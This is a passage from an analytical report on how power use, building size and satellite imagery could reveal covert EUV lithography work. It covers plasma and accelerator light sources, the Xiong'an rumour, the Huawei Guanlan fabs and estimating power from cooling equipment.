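A full-power stand needs a drive laser, a vacuum vessel for the plasma, pumps, hydrogen and enough cooling to remove about a megawatt of heat. The laser could be in the next room instead of on the floor below. From outside, the building might look like a laboratory with an unusually large transformer and more chillers than usual.

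The best-known example is San Diego, where ASML develops light sources, according to its *San Diego at a glance*. ASML first demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source in April 2025, according to its *Our business strategy*. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, told Reuters in 2026 that this was no "parlor trick" that worked only for a very short time. Run time matters for detection because running a source for a few seconds hardly affects a monthly electricity bill, while an endurance test can keep a stand at full load for days.

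Even a test stand for a 1,000-watt source would probably draw no more than 2 megawatts, the upper estimate for a whole scanner with such a source. A plastics factory or a small data centre may draw as much, so the load would be ordinary on an industrial estate but more unusual on a university campus or in an office district. A full-power stand would therefore be easier to hide among factories than at a research institute, where one might expect to find it.

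An EUV discharge source does not need the big laser. It uses a strong pulse of current between two electrodes to turn tin vapour or another gas into plasma. It needs a high-voltage power supply, a vacuum chamber and cooling for the electrodes, which can all fit in one laboratory room. If such a source turned 0.1 per cent of its electricity into usable EUV light, producing 15 watts of light would take only 15 kilowatts of electricity. But the current wears down the electrodes and the debris dirties the mirrors, so the design is hard to scale up to hundreds of watts of light.

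### The 15-watt source in Shanghai

The prototype that Langdao Silex showed in October 2026 is a good example of a weak light source. The company grew out of a gas-discharge plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Despite that background, its source is laser-driven, like ASML's. The company says 90 per cent of the components are Chinese.

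Scaling KEK's figure down in proportion to the light gives 66 kilowatts for a 15-watt source, but pumps, cooling and electronics use some power regardless of the light output. If this fixed overhead is 10 per cent of the full-size source's 1.1 megawatts and the rest scales with the light, the 15-watt source would need 110 plus 59 kilowatts, or about 170. With an overhead of 30 per cent, it would need about 375 kilowatts.

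The 30 per cent case is probably too pessimistic, because a small source can use smaller pumps and less hydrogen. But an early design may well turn less of its laser light into EUV. If it needed twice as much electricity for each watt of light, the 10 per cent case would rise to about 230 kilowatts. The 15 watts is also uncertain. KEK's figure is for light that leaves the source and enters the scanner. If Langdao Silex measured its light at the plasma instead, less than 15 watts would be usable, and the estimated load would fall too.

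None of these loads would stand out in a laboratory building. A building the size of ASML's in San Jose would draw about 590 kilowatts if it averaged 30 watts per square metre. The source would add between a tenth and two-thirds to that while it was running, and less to the monthly bill if it ran only during working hours. A new server room or a better ventilation system could add as much. The building would need no special substation, and a few gas cylinders might supply enough hydrogen.

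An outsider who found an EUV source would still not know what it was for. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who compares the Chinese prototype with the work of Esol, a South Korean company that develops EUV sources for inspection equipment. Ahn argues that one could also present Esol's source as a breakthrough, although it means little for commercial chip production. Weak EUV sources have legitimate uses, so most laboratories that own one are probably not trying to build a scanner.

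The source should become easier to notice as it improves. Langdao Silex expects commercialising it to take another three to five years, and Li names output power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. Work on either would use more electricity, since a more powerful source draws more power and a stability test must run for a long time. By KEK's ratio, a 100-watt source would need 440 kilowatts plus overhead. Somewhere around that level, many laboratory buildings would need a larger grid connection, or the company would have to move its stand to a factory. An outsider could watch for such a change at a known company, but it would be far harder to find an unknown laboratory with the same equipment.

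### The scale at which a site stands out

Assembly becomes easy to spot when many machines are being built at once. About 23 machines in assembly, a third of them running, would draw an average of 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find data centres that draw more than this. The halls would cover between 23,000 and 46,000 square metres. A maker that took 22 weeks per machine would have 23 in assembly if it built about 54 scanners a year, close to ASML's current output. A beginner that took 18 months per machine would have as many in assembly at only 15 a year.

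A hall for five machines a year would normally stay well below that level and look like many other medium-sized factories with cleanrooms. The hydrogen and the load would help identify it only if an outsider already had some other reason to suspect it. A single full-power test stand has a similar load in a smaller building. It is distinctive mainly in an unexpected location, though a 15-watt stand is not distinctive even there.

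## Would an accelerator-based light source be easier to find?

A country that cannot build a good plasma source could make its EUV light with an electron accelerator instead. The accelerator's building would be larger than a source test stand and less like an ordinary factory, so it would be easier to spot in satellite images. But most big accelerators are used for scientific research, so an outsider might find the building without learning what it is for.

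Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have designed a storage ring for this purpose, based on steady-state microbunching (SSMB). The Japanese laboratory KEK and the American start-up xLight have each designed an energy-recovery free-electron laser. All three are still designs, although teams have tested some of the physics on smaller machines.

### Why clumped electrons give more light

Electrons moving at nearly the speed of light emit light when a magnet bends their path. In an ordinary storage ring, they travel in bunches millimetres to centimetres long, at least tens of thousands of times the EUV wavelength. The light waves from different electrons are therefore out of step and partly cancel. On average, N electrons emit N times the power of one.

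If the electrons all sit within a small fraction of a wavelength, their waves rise and fall together. Ten waves in step add up to a wave ten times as high. Power goes with the square of the height, so the ten electrons give 100 times the power of one. Tang and Deng (2022), in *Steady-state micro-bunching accelerator light source*, give the general formula:

P(N) = P(1) × [N + N(N − 1) × b²]

Here b is the bunching factor, which is 0 if the electrons are spread out evenly and 1 if they are all at the same point. For a bell-shaped clump with standard deviation σ and light of wavelength λ, b = exp[−½(2πσ/λ)²].

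Tsinghua's design depends on squeezing electrons into a few nanometres. Each clump holds about 22,000 electrons and is 3 nanometres long. At a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, this makes b² about 0.14, so the clump gives roughly 3,100 times as much light as the same electrons would if they were spread out. The gain drops to about ten times for a 6-nanometre clump, and there is practically none at 10 nanometres. These figures ignore the width of the beam, which also weakens the effect.

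Free-electron lasers also use clumped electrons. The electrons pass once through a long row of magnets, and the light they emit pushes them into clumps, which then emit more light. This process is designed to run away, and it spoils the beam. An SSMB ring would form the clumps with an outside laser and reuse the electrons on every lap, millions of times a second. Feikes (2023), in *Exploring the essential Conditions Enabling Steady-State Microbunching*, compares the power from a 100-metre ring of this type to that of a superconducting free-electron laser many kilometres long. KEK's design is far shorter, so the comparison overstates the ring's advantage.

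### How a laser holds the clumps

An ordinary ring keeps its electrons in bunches with a radio-frequency cavity, a metal chamber with an oscillating electric field. Electrons that arrive early get a different push from those that arrive late, which gathers them together over many laps. The field's wavelength is up to about a metre, so the bunches are long and far apart.

SSMB replaces the cavity with a laser, whose wavelength is about a million times shorter. A laser's electric field points sideways, so it cannot speed up an electron flying straight ahead. The electrons therefore pass through an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles, which makes them weave from side to side. The laser can then give energy to some electrons and take it from others, depending on where each one sits in the light wave.

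Electrons with different energies then take slightly different times to complete a lap of the ring, so differences in energy become differences in position and the electrons gather at intervals of one laser wavelength. The laser repeats the push on the next lap. For this to work, the ring has to bring each electron back to the same place in the wave to within a fraction of a micrometre.

### What the Berlin experiment showed

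A team from Tsinghua and two German institutes tested the principle at the Metrology Light Source in Berlin, a ring 48 metres in circumference, and published the result in 2021. They lowered the beam energy from the usual 630 million electronvolts (MeV) to 250 MeV and retuned the magnets. According to Feikes, these changes cut the typical drift of an electron over one lap from 255 to 0.17 micrometres.

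A single laser pulse with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres then hit about five of the roughly 20 bunches in the ring. One lap later, after 160 billionths of a second, those bunches shone more brightly than the rest. The extra light passed through a filter that blocked most of the ordinary light, and its intensity grew with the square of the number of electrons, as the formula predicts. The team had to look for it at 532 nanometres, half the laser's wavelength, because the laser pulse would have destroyed a detector set to 1,064 nanometres.

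This is good evidence that electrons can keep their place precisely enough over a whole lap to form clumps. But the laser acted only once, so it did not hold the clumps in place, and the test did not show the "steady state" in the name. The wavelength was also about 40 times longer than EUV, and the test was not meant to produce useful power.

A second phase of the experiment began in 2025 with a laser that can act on the electrons on every lap. Kruschinski, Grossman and colleagues report in *Quasi-Steady-State Microbunching from Multi-Turn Laser Modulation at the Metrology Light Source* that the electrons still gave off the extra light after up to 1,000 laser pulses in a row, or 0.16 milliseconds. They think the electrons may already have settled into a nearly steady state. However, the light after many pulses was stronger than their simulation predicted, and they had not yet shown how the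 timing between the laser and the electrons affects the result.

### Tsinghua's two designs

Tang and Deng describe a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, with electrons of at least 400 MeV and a beam current of at least 1 ampere. It should deliver at least 1 kilowatt of EUV light within the 2 per cent band that the scanner's mirrors can use. An electron gun and a 400 MeV linear accelerator would feed a "stretcher ring", which turns the pulses into an even stream before they enter the main ring. There the laser would keep the electrons in clumps tens of nanometres long, and a special section would squeeze them to 3 nanometres just before they radiate.

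That last squeeze, into nanometre clumps, turned out to be the hard part. In *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source*, published in July, Deng, Chao and colleagues (2026) explain that one method needs about 1 gigawatt of laser power, while the best optical cavities store about 1 megawatt. Another needs less laser power, but electrons scattering off each other cause problems. So the 2022 figures were targets for a machine that nobody yet knew how to build.

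The new design avoids the problem by letting the laser's effect cancel out:

1. A first laser keeps the electrons in fairly loose clumps, about 250 nanometres long.
2. Magnets stretch these clumps until neighbouring electrons have almost the same energy.
3. A second laser adds a weak ripple in energy, and more magnets turn the ripple into fine layers of electrons 13.5 nanometres apart.
4. The layers radiate EUV light in an undulator less than 2 metres long.
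5. A third laser and a mirror-image set of magnets undo the ripple and restore the loose clumps for the next lap.

Because the electrons in each slice have nearly the same energy, a gentle push from 1 megawatt of stored laser light is enough. The cavity builds this up from only about 100 watts of incoming laser light, so the lasers would hardly affect electricity use.

The beam energy is now 600 MeV and the average current 0.5 amperes, for the same kilowatt of EUV. The large addition is 52 metres of wigglers, strong superconducting magnets that shake the electrons so that they radiate away their random motion. The electrons lose 97 kilowatts in the wigglers, almost a hundred times the EUV output.

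Deng and colleagues acknowledge that problems remain. The third laser cannot cancel the ripple perfectly, and every error adds to the random motion that the wigglers have to remove. Their figures assume that an electron's position shifts by only 0.14 nanometres, about the width of an atom, between the second and third lasers. By their formulas, doubling that error would require the wigglers to radiate about four times as much power, or nearly 400 kilowatts. They also have to keep the lasers in step with the electrons and work out how such a dense beam affects itself.

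A group in Shanghai is working on a competing ring, described in *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the electrons in ordinary bunches and sends them through a side branch, where a laser clumps them briefly and they radiate. The bunches then return to the ring to recover. The ring doesn't have to preserve tiny clumps for a whole lap, but the bunches have to recover very quickly. The ring has a circumference of 172.8 metres, a beam energy of 1,400 MeV, a current of 1 ampere and 12 superconducting wigglers. Each electron loses 1.1 MeV per lap, so the beam radiates 1.1 megawatts to produce several hundred watts of EUV.

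### How large would the building be?

Tsinghua's ring, at 100 to 150 metres in circumference, would be 32 to 48 metres across, and the Shanghai ring would be 55. With a metre or two of shielding and some room for equipment, Tsinghua's ring would need a hall about 40 to 60 metres wide. The injector would need additional space. If its accelerating sections gain 20 MeV per metre, which is typical for this kind of machine, reaching 400 MeV would take 20 metres, or perhaps 30 with the gaps between sections. The stretcher ring could go next to the main ring or on top of it.

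The ring does not have to be round, either. Tang and Deng estimate that the curved parts of a 400 MeV ring would total about 60 metres. The builders could split the remaining 40 to 90 metres into two straight sections, making a racetrack about 19 metres wide and 39 to 64 metres long that would fit in a long factory hall with an ordinary roof. The weak-strong design already needs long straight sections for its 52 metres of wigglers, so someone looking only for round buildings could easily miss such a ring.

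Beijing's new High Energy Photon Source, a research facility, has a ring about 1.36 kilometres around and 430 metres across, roughly nine to 14 times as wide as Tsinghua's. Jiao (2025), in *建设进展* (Construction Progress), gives a site of 976 mu (65 hectares), a cost of 4.76 billion yuan and a construction period from 2019 to 2025. The ring has to be so large because it makes hard X-rays, whose photons carry at least 200 times as much energy as EUV photons. A ring that size is visible from space, but a lithography source doesn't need one nearly so large.

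An SSMB building would be about the size of the assembly hall an experienced maker would need to build five scanners a year, so observers could not identify it by its size, though they might by its shape.

### How much electricity would the ring use?

Neither of Tsinghua's design papers gives the facility's total power. A metered figure from a compact research ring would be the best guide, but the estimate below adds up the power used by each part of the weak-strong design. Only the first row draws on published figures. These are the radiated energy to replace, about 100 kilowatts, and the 30 per cent radio-frequency efficiency that Nakamura and colleagues at KEK assume for their own machine and call rather low. The upper efficiency of 60 per cent and all the other rows are assumptions.

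| Part of the SSMB facility | Load (MW) |
|---|---|
| Replacing the radiated energy, at 30–60% efficiency | 0.2–0.3 |
| Keeping 26 superconducting wigglers cold | 0.2–0.6 |
| Other magnets, injector, pumps and lasers | 0.3–0.6 |
| Cooling water, ventilation and controls | 0.3–0.5 |
| Total | 1.0–2.0 |

The ring would use one or two megawatts, about as much as a single EUV scanner with a plasma source, so its electricity use would make it no easier to find than a full-power test stand. It would use more if the errors in the beam are larger than Tsinghua hopes. With four times the wiggler radiation, replacing the lost energy would take 0.7 to 1.3 megawatts instead of 0.2 to 0.3, and the extra wigglers would also need cooling.

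The Shanghai ring would stand out more. Replacing the 1.1 megawatts it loses as radiation would take 1.8 to 3.7 megawatts of electricity at the same efficiencies, not counting magnets or cooling.

### KEK's free-electron laser

KEK's machine sends each electron round only once. A superconducting linear accelerator brings the electrons to 800 MeV, a bend compresses the bunches, and a row of undulators turns part of the electrons' energy into EUV light. The electrons then re-enter the accelerator half a wave out of step, which returns their energy to the electric field to accelerate the next electrons.

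Without this energy recovery, the design would need too much power to be practical. A 10-milliampere beam at 800 MeV carries 8 megawatts, and a radio-frequency supply with 30 per cent efficiency would draw about 27 megawatts to provide it. With recovery, Nakamura and colleagues expect the supply to need only 1.3 megawatts. The electrons enter the beam dump at about 11 MeV, so the dump absorbs around 0.1 megawatts.

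Refrigeration uses the most electricity, at 3.2 megawatts, because superconducting cavities work at a few degrees above absolute zero, where removing one watt of heat takes hundreds of watts of electricity. Other components use 1.0 megawatts and infrastructure uses 1.5, which brings the total to 7.0 megawatts for 10 kilowatts of EUV, enough to supply ten scanners with a kilowatt each.

These figures are on the cautious side, because the refrigeration includes a 50 per cent margin and KEK's simulation actually gives 17.8 kilowatts of light. But the experiments are far behind the simulation. KEK's small test accelerator has produced infrared light at about 17.5 MeV, in short bursts and without recovering the energy. In a separate run without laser light, it recovered nearly all the energy from a beam of 0.25 milliamperes, a fortieth of the planned current.

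Figures for ASML's 2018 machine suggest that a scanner uses about 0.3 megawatts for everything except its light source. At that rate, ten scanners and KEK's accelerator source would together draw about 10 megawatts, compared with 12.6 for ten of ASML's current machines. The accelerator therefore saves some electricity in a large fab, but it would be a poor choice for a small secret programme. Its refrigeration has to run however many scanners it serves, so a programme with one scanner would still need most of the source's 7 megawatts.

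The building would be long and narrow. Tang and Deng estimate that a superconducting free-electron laser for lithography would be several hundred metres long and cost several billion, presumably in yuan, compared with several hundred million to a billion for an SSMB ring. KEK's cost estimate of $400 million is consistent with their figure for the laser. Superconducting cavities usually gain 10 to 20 MeV per metre, so reaching 800 MeV takes 40 to 80 metres of cavities, or perhaps twice that including the gaps between them. With the undulators and the bends at each end, a hall about 200 metres long and a few tens of metres wide is a reasonable guess. A hall that size would be hard to hide above ground, although builders could put the accelerator in a tunnel.

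### xLight's plans

xLight wants to sell EUV light to chipmakers as a utility, like water or gas. Its slides for a 2024 workshop, Nguyen (2024), in *High-average-power ERL FEL for EUV Lithography*, promise 2 kilowatts of EUV to each of up to 20 scanners, for 400 kilowatts of electricity per scanner. A full installation would therefore draw 8 megawatts and produce 40 kilowatts of light.

That is 200 watts of electricity per watt of EUV, against 700 for KEK. Part of the gap comes from KEK's caution, since its ratio would be about 330 if its machine reached the simulated 17.8 kilowatts and did not need the refrigeration margin. xLight's figure is still optimistic for a machine that had not been built when the company gave the figure. The slides cite a free-electron laser at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia, which reached 10 kilowatts, as proof that high power is possible, but that machine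 made infrared light.

Laboratory accelerators run about 90 per cent of the time, which is too little for a fab. xLight plans to install two accelerators, so that one can take over when the other stops, and expects 98 per cent availability. A secret programme could accept the stoppages and build only one. In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce signed a non-binding letter of intent to put up to $150 million into an xLight prototype in Albany, New York.

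The table compares the designs. The entries marked "est." are rough estimates from the figures above, and none of the loads includes the scanners.

| Design | Beam energy (MeV) | Size | EUV (kW) | Load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMB ring, Tang and Deng | 400 or more | 100–150 m round | 1 or more | about 1 (est.) |
| Weak-strong SSMB ring, Deng and colleagues | 600 | not given | 1 | 1–2 (est.) |
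| Shanghai ring, Lu and colleagues | 1,400 | 172.8 m round | several tenths | 3–5 (est.) |
| KEK free-electron laser, Nakamura and colleagues | 800 | about 200 m long (est.) | 10 | 7 |
| xLight free-electron laser, Nguyen | not given | not given | up to 40 | 8 |

### Shielding and refrigeration

Fast electrons that strike metal produce X-rays and neutrons, so an accelerator needs thick walls and usually a thick roof. A tunnel 150 metres long, 3 metres wide and 3 metres high needs about 1,650 cubic metres of concrete if its walls and roof are a metre thick. That is roughly 200 lorry loads, or about a ninth of what ASML poured under its 2015 cleanroom. The concrete would be visible during construction, but a lightweight roof could cover it afterwards.

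A free-electron laser needs heavier shielding than a storage ring. The beam in a 150-metre SSMB ring would contain only about 150 joules at any moment, and the ring loses its electrons slowly. The beam in KEK's free-electron laser carries 8 million joules every second. If one electron in 100,000 strayed into the wall, the stray electrons would produce a constant 80 watts of radiation. Builders may prefer to bury a free-electron laser, and the excavation would be a better clue than the finished site. Accelerators also need radiation permits in most countries, and these would appear in records rather than images.

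The refrigeration plant is harder to bury. A helium plant of KEK's size needs large compressors, gas tanks and a way to get rid of about 3 megawatts of heat. It also runs day and night, because warming the cavities and cooling them again takes days. An outsider with electricity data would see a load that hardly falls at weekends, even when the beam is off. Data centres and chip fabs have flat loads too, but helium tanks are less common. An SSMB ring would give much weaker signs, since its wigglers could use small coolers that fit indoors, and the 2022 design does not rely on wigglers.

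An accelerator would also remove some of the clues that reveal a plasma source, because it needs no 20-kilowatt drive laser and no tin. Tang and Deng expect the mirrors to stay clean for much longer without tin debris, so the scanners would probably need much less hydrogen.

### Why the scanners have to be nearby

The EUV light has to travel from the accelerator to the scanner in a vacuum pipe, and it loses at least 30 per cent of its power at each ordinary mirror. Mirrors that the light strikes at a very shallow angle absorb less, but they can only turn it slightly. At the angle of 0.1 milliradians that Tang and Deng give, the beam would widen by only about 2 centimetres over 100 metres. The greater difficulty is keeping a long line of mirrors aligned while the ground moves.

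In xLight's drawings, the accelerator stands at ground level beside the fab, and the light enters from below the cleanroom. One source could supply two neighbouring fabs. In *Update of Tsinghua SSMB EUV Light Source Development*, Deng (2022) also wants each facility to serve several scanners.

A secret scanner in a known fab, the case that a registry handles worst, would be easier to find if its light came from an accelerator. A plasma source is part of the scanner and can go into any fab without changes to the building. An accelerator used to print chips in quantity needs its own hall, connected to the fab and within perhaps a few hundred metres of it. Satellites can watch the surroundings of known fabs, and there are few innocent reasons to build a ring or a 200-metre tunnel next to one.

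An accelerator with no fab nearby is much harder to judge. It could be a test machine for lithography, but it could also serve physicists who study materials or produce EUV light for inspecting masks. Tang and Deng count more than 50 synchrotron light sources in operation or under construction worldwide, and more than seven large X-ray free-electron lasers. That is few enough for an analyst to check every one, which would be impossible for all the buildings with cleanrooms or large chillers. But a country would not need to hide the accelerator, because it could announce a new research facility and run the lithography work as one experiment among many.

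### The Xiong'an rumour

In September 2023 a picture of a huge ring-shaped building site spread on the Chinese internet. According to the rumour, Tsinghua had scaled up ASML's lithography machine, and China was building the giant version in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. On 18 September the China Electronics Engineering Design Institute, which had worked on the project in the picture, clarified that it was the High Energy Photon Source in Huairou, on the other side of Beijing (Fan, 2023, *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine Plant*).

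A week after the correction, Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology... Promoting Localization Amid US Sanctions* cited a South China Morning Post report that China was pushing to build a large SSMB-based lithography factory in Xiong'an. This version of the story mentioned Tsinghua's real research, which made it sound more plausible, but it did not identify a site that anyone could check.

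The size of the ring in the picture would have been enough to cast doubt on the rumour. Tsinghua had published its design the year before, with a ring of at most 150 metres. The ring in the picture was nine times that size and belonged to a public project that had been under construction since 2019. The people who spread the rumour correctly recognised the building as an accelerator but guessed at its purpose. Professional analysts searching for secret light sources would face the same problem, although they would at least know what dimensions to expect.

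The photon source has since turned out to be what its builders said it was. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *高能同步辐射光源计划年内正式运行* (High Energy Photon Source Plans to Begin Formal Operation This Year), report that the facility started trial operation in December 2025. By the end of April 2026, it had supported nearly 300 research projects and received more than 1,000 visiting users.

### Does an SSMB light source exist?

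As far as is publicly known, nobody has built or started building an SSMB ring for EUV light. In 2021 a press release on the website of WISTA, which runs a science park in Berlin, quoted Feikes as saying that a source for lithography was already being planned near Beijing. This may have fed later stories about a factory. But in December 2023, three months after the rumour, a slide by Feikes still described the project as "trying to get fund". The slide drew on material from 2020, so it is weak evidence of the project's status in late 2023.

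More recent work is still about design. *Steady state microbunching high power light source* (Pan, Chao and colleagues, September 2025) announced a complete design for a kilowatt source and said that research on the key technologies was under way. *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for a May 2026 conference, offered only 350 watts but described all its parameters as consistent with each other "for the first time". The conference page appears to show that Zhao and colleagues withdrew the poster. The weak-strong design followed two months later, with a kilowatt of EUV and a list of open problems.

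The people who would most likely have to design a secret ring were still publishing new ways to form the clumps in July 2026, and the Berlin experiment had not yet shown that a laser can hold them steadily even at 1,064 nanometres. A country in a hurry would do better with a plasma source, which already works and is easier to hide. A secret ring could still exist without any of these papers mentioning it.

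## What can satellite images establish about a suspected site?

Satellites can photograph the outdoor signs of a scanner programme, such as hydrogen tanks and large chillers. Anyone can buy such images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and older or coarser images are free.

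### Optical, radar and thermal sensors

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most of the world's land about every five days, and their images are free. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, so a foundation pit of 20 by 30 metres would fill only six pixels. In October 2024, a Sentinel-2 image of a data-centre site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed a dark line inside the perimeter. Only a sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

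Commercial satellites take much sharper pictures. The Federation of American Scientists recommends pixels of 50 centimetres or less for recognising features such as substations and cooling towers. Counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. The largest commercial fleets can usually photograph a site again within a day or so if the weather is clear.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, which is useful in a cloudy place like southern China. The radar company Iceye has announced a satellite with a resolution as fine as 11 centimetres (Jewett 2026, *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). Radar images have no natural colour and are harder to interpret than photographs, and a metal roof blocks microwaves as well as light.

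Thermal satellites measure the infrared that warm surfaces give off. The American Landsat satellites have 100-metre thermal pixels, and one of the pair passes over any given place every eight days. HotSat-1, from the British company SatVu, had 3.5-metre pixels when looking straight down and could return to a site every one or two days, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). It could also detect temperature differences of less than 2 degrees Celsius, but it failed in December 2023, six months after launch. Its successor began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Hydrosat (2026) has announced a group of thermal satellites that would cover the world's land daily, but sharp thermal images are scarce for now.

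### Before and after the roof closes

Satellite images show most about a building during construction, before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of a data centre's foundations could show how many rows of computers it will hold. In a hall for assembling lithography scanners, an analyst could look for thick slabs that are separate from the rest of the floor. The number of slabs would suggest how many assembly bays the hall will have.

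The pit is visible only briefly, but clouds alone are unlikely to hide it the whole time. Sentinel-2 would pass about eight times over a pit left open for six weeks. If clouds hide the site on 60 per cent of days, the chance that they spoil every pass is 0.6⁸, or just under 2 per cent. The real risk is higher because cloudy days tend to cluster, but radar can image the site through cloud. A large tent over the pit would be a bigger problem, as would a refit that needs no pit.

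An analyst who becomes suspicious of a building today can look up when its site was bare ground, because the Sentinel-2 archive goes back to 2015. Shadows in a sharper image may also allow an estimate of how deep the builders dug, but sharp images from the right weeks may not exist, since commercial satellites mostly photograph places that somebody has paid for.

Once a building has its roof, optical satellite images show only the equipment outside, the traffic and any extensions. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that such images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a working site, where little changes from month to month. Even the grid connection may be hidden, because substations in China are often inside plain rectangular buildings.

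Radar satellites can detect lorries at night, when a scanner maker might move its modules, but only if a satellite passes over while the lorries are there. Thermal images add the most at this stage because they can show whether a chiller is running.

### Three factories in Guanlan

The most useful public case involves three chip-industry plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* (FT) reported that the Chinese technology company Huawei was behind all of them. The newspaper compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, which heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* credits to Planet Labs. The FT's reporters also visited the area and spoke to people familiar with the plants.

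The images showed the dates and scale of construction. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the opening of the FT's article, which reports that construction started in 2022 and went quickly, and that the plants share a distinctive style. The style suggests a common client or architect but isn't enough to identify one.

The company names and products came from people, who told the FT that Huawei operated one of the plants and would make 7-nanometre phone and AI processors there. The FT linked the second plant to SwaySure, a maker of memory chips, and the third to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment. It described shared staff, technology and investment behind the scenes, although Asia Business Daily notes that Huawei denied any connection with either firm. The FT cites its site visits together with its sources as evidence of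 Huawei's role, so it is unclear what the visits added, though a reporter at the gate can at least read signs and talk to workers.

Of the three companies, SiCarrier is the most relevant to a search for scanners, because one of its subsidiaries is developing advanced DUV equipment. But its plant looks much like the neighbouring two, even though the companies make quite different things, so an analyst with only satellite images would have had little reason to pick it out.

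The pictures also did not settle whether Huawei's own plant was running. heise online wrote that Huawei had apparently put it into operation. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), summarising the same FT report, said construction was nearly complete and full operation was at least a year away. TrendForce also describes the images as showing the SwaySure and SiCarrier plants. If they showed only those two, the claims about Huawei's plant rested mainly on human sources. However, according to heise online's caption, the April 2025 picture shows all three plants.

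*Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, by Tsai and Li, later cited sources who said that the plant the FT called Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. It also reported that a satellite analysis by the South Korean outlet The Elec suggested that SwaySure runs three fabs. The FT and The Elec both had satellite images, but they disagreed about whose factories these were.

There may be no single answer to whose site it is. Tsai and Li report that a state investment fund owns the Shenzhen chip firms on paper, while industry insiders say Huawei runs them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, likewise believe that Huawei owns and operates the fabs that SiCarrier's money is helping to build.

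Whether Huawei and SwaySure were working together was still unclear in 2026, and better satellite images would not have settled it. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the two companies and the government were planning a memory plant together in Shenzhen. But tbreak traces that story to a single account on X, and none of the parties has confirmed it. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* describes the US government's trade blacklist as the strongest evidence that the companies work as one network.

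A physical link between two buildings is better evidence than a shared style. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe a bridge that carries wafers between two SMIC fabs. One is under US sanctions, and the other is allowed to import equipment for making older kinds of chips. They argue that the two are effectively one fab and that SMIC is surely sharing equipment between them. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a satellite image of the bridge does not show what crosses it. An inspector looking for an undeclared scanner should at least ask to see both buildings.

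### Power estimates from cooling equipment

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, uses satellite images to estimate how much power they can draw. The method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the fact that nearly all the electricity in a data centre becomes heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure them. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the capacity of each unit. Two formulas turn this into power:

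IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

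At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are less precise. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's prediction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the prediction was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, but the model had been partly tuned on those figures. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

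Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised was unrealistic for a building that size. Some of Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model does not cover them.

A single scanner gives off far too little heat for this method to detect. Each of the Omaha fans handles about 15 megawatts of cooling, so a 1.3-megawatt scanner would need less than a tenth of a fan. If a fab's visible cooling suggests 50 megawatts, an error of a factor of 1.4 either way means the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 70 megawatts. An extra scanner would add less than 3 per cent to a 50-megawatt load.

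An assembly hall would be a fairer test, because scanners could account for much of its load. If an analyst counts the chillers and estimates their total capacity at 6 megawatts, the true capacity is probably between 4.3 and 8.4 megawatts. If offices and cleanroom air need 3 megawatts of that, 1.3 to 5.4 megawatts are left, enough for one to four scanners.

But the 3 megawatts is a guess too, and this is the bigger problem with applying the method to a mixed-use building. A data centre has one main source of heat, so a standard ratio such as PUE works reasonably well. A cleanroom building has no standard ratio between the chillers on the roof and the machines inside, because it may also contain offices, laboratories, ovens and vacuum pumps, and its air handling alone can take a large and variable share of the cooling. Builders also install spare chillers, and one large spare unit could cool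 a whole scanner. The method would miss groundwater cooling like ASML's entirely.

### A scanner's heat from orbit

A thermal image measures heat more directly, but a scanner's heat is surprisingly hard to pick out. Take the often-quoted figure of 1.17 megawatts for an EUV scanner and spread it evenly over one Landsat pixel:

1,170,000 watts ÷ (100 m × 100 m) = 117 watts per square metre

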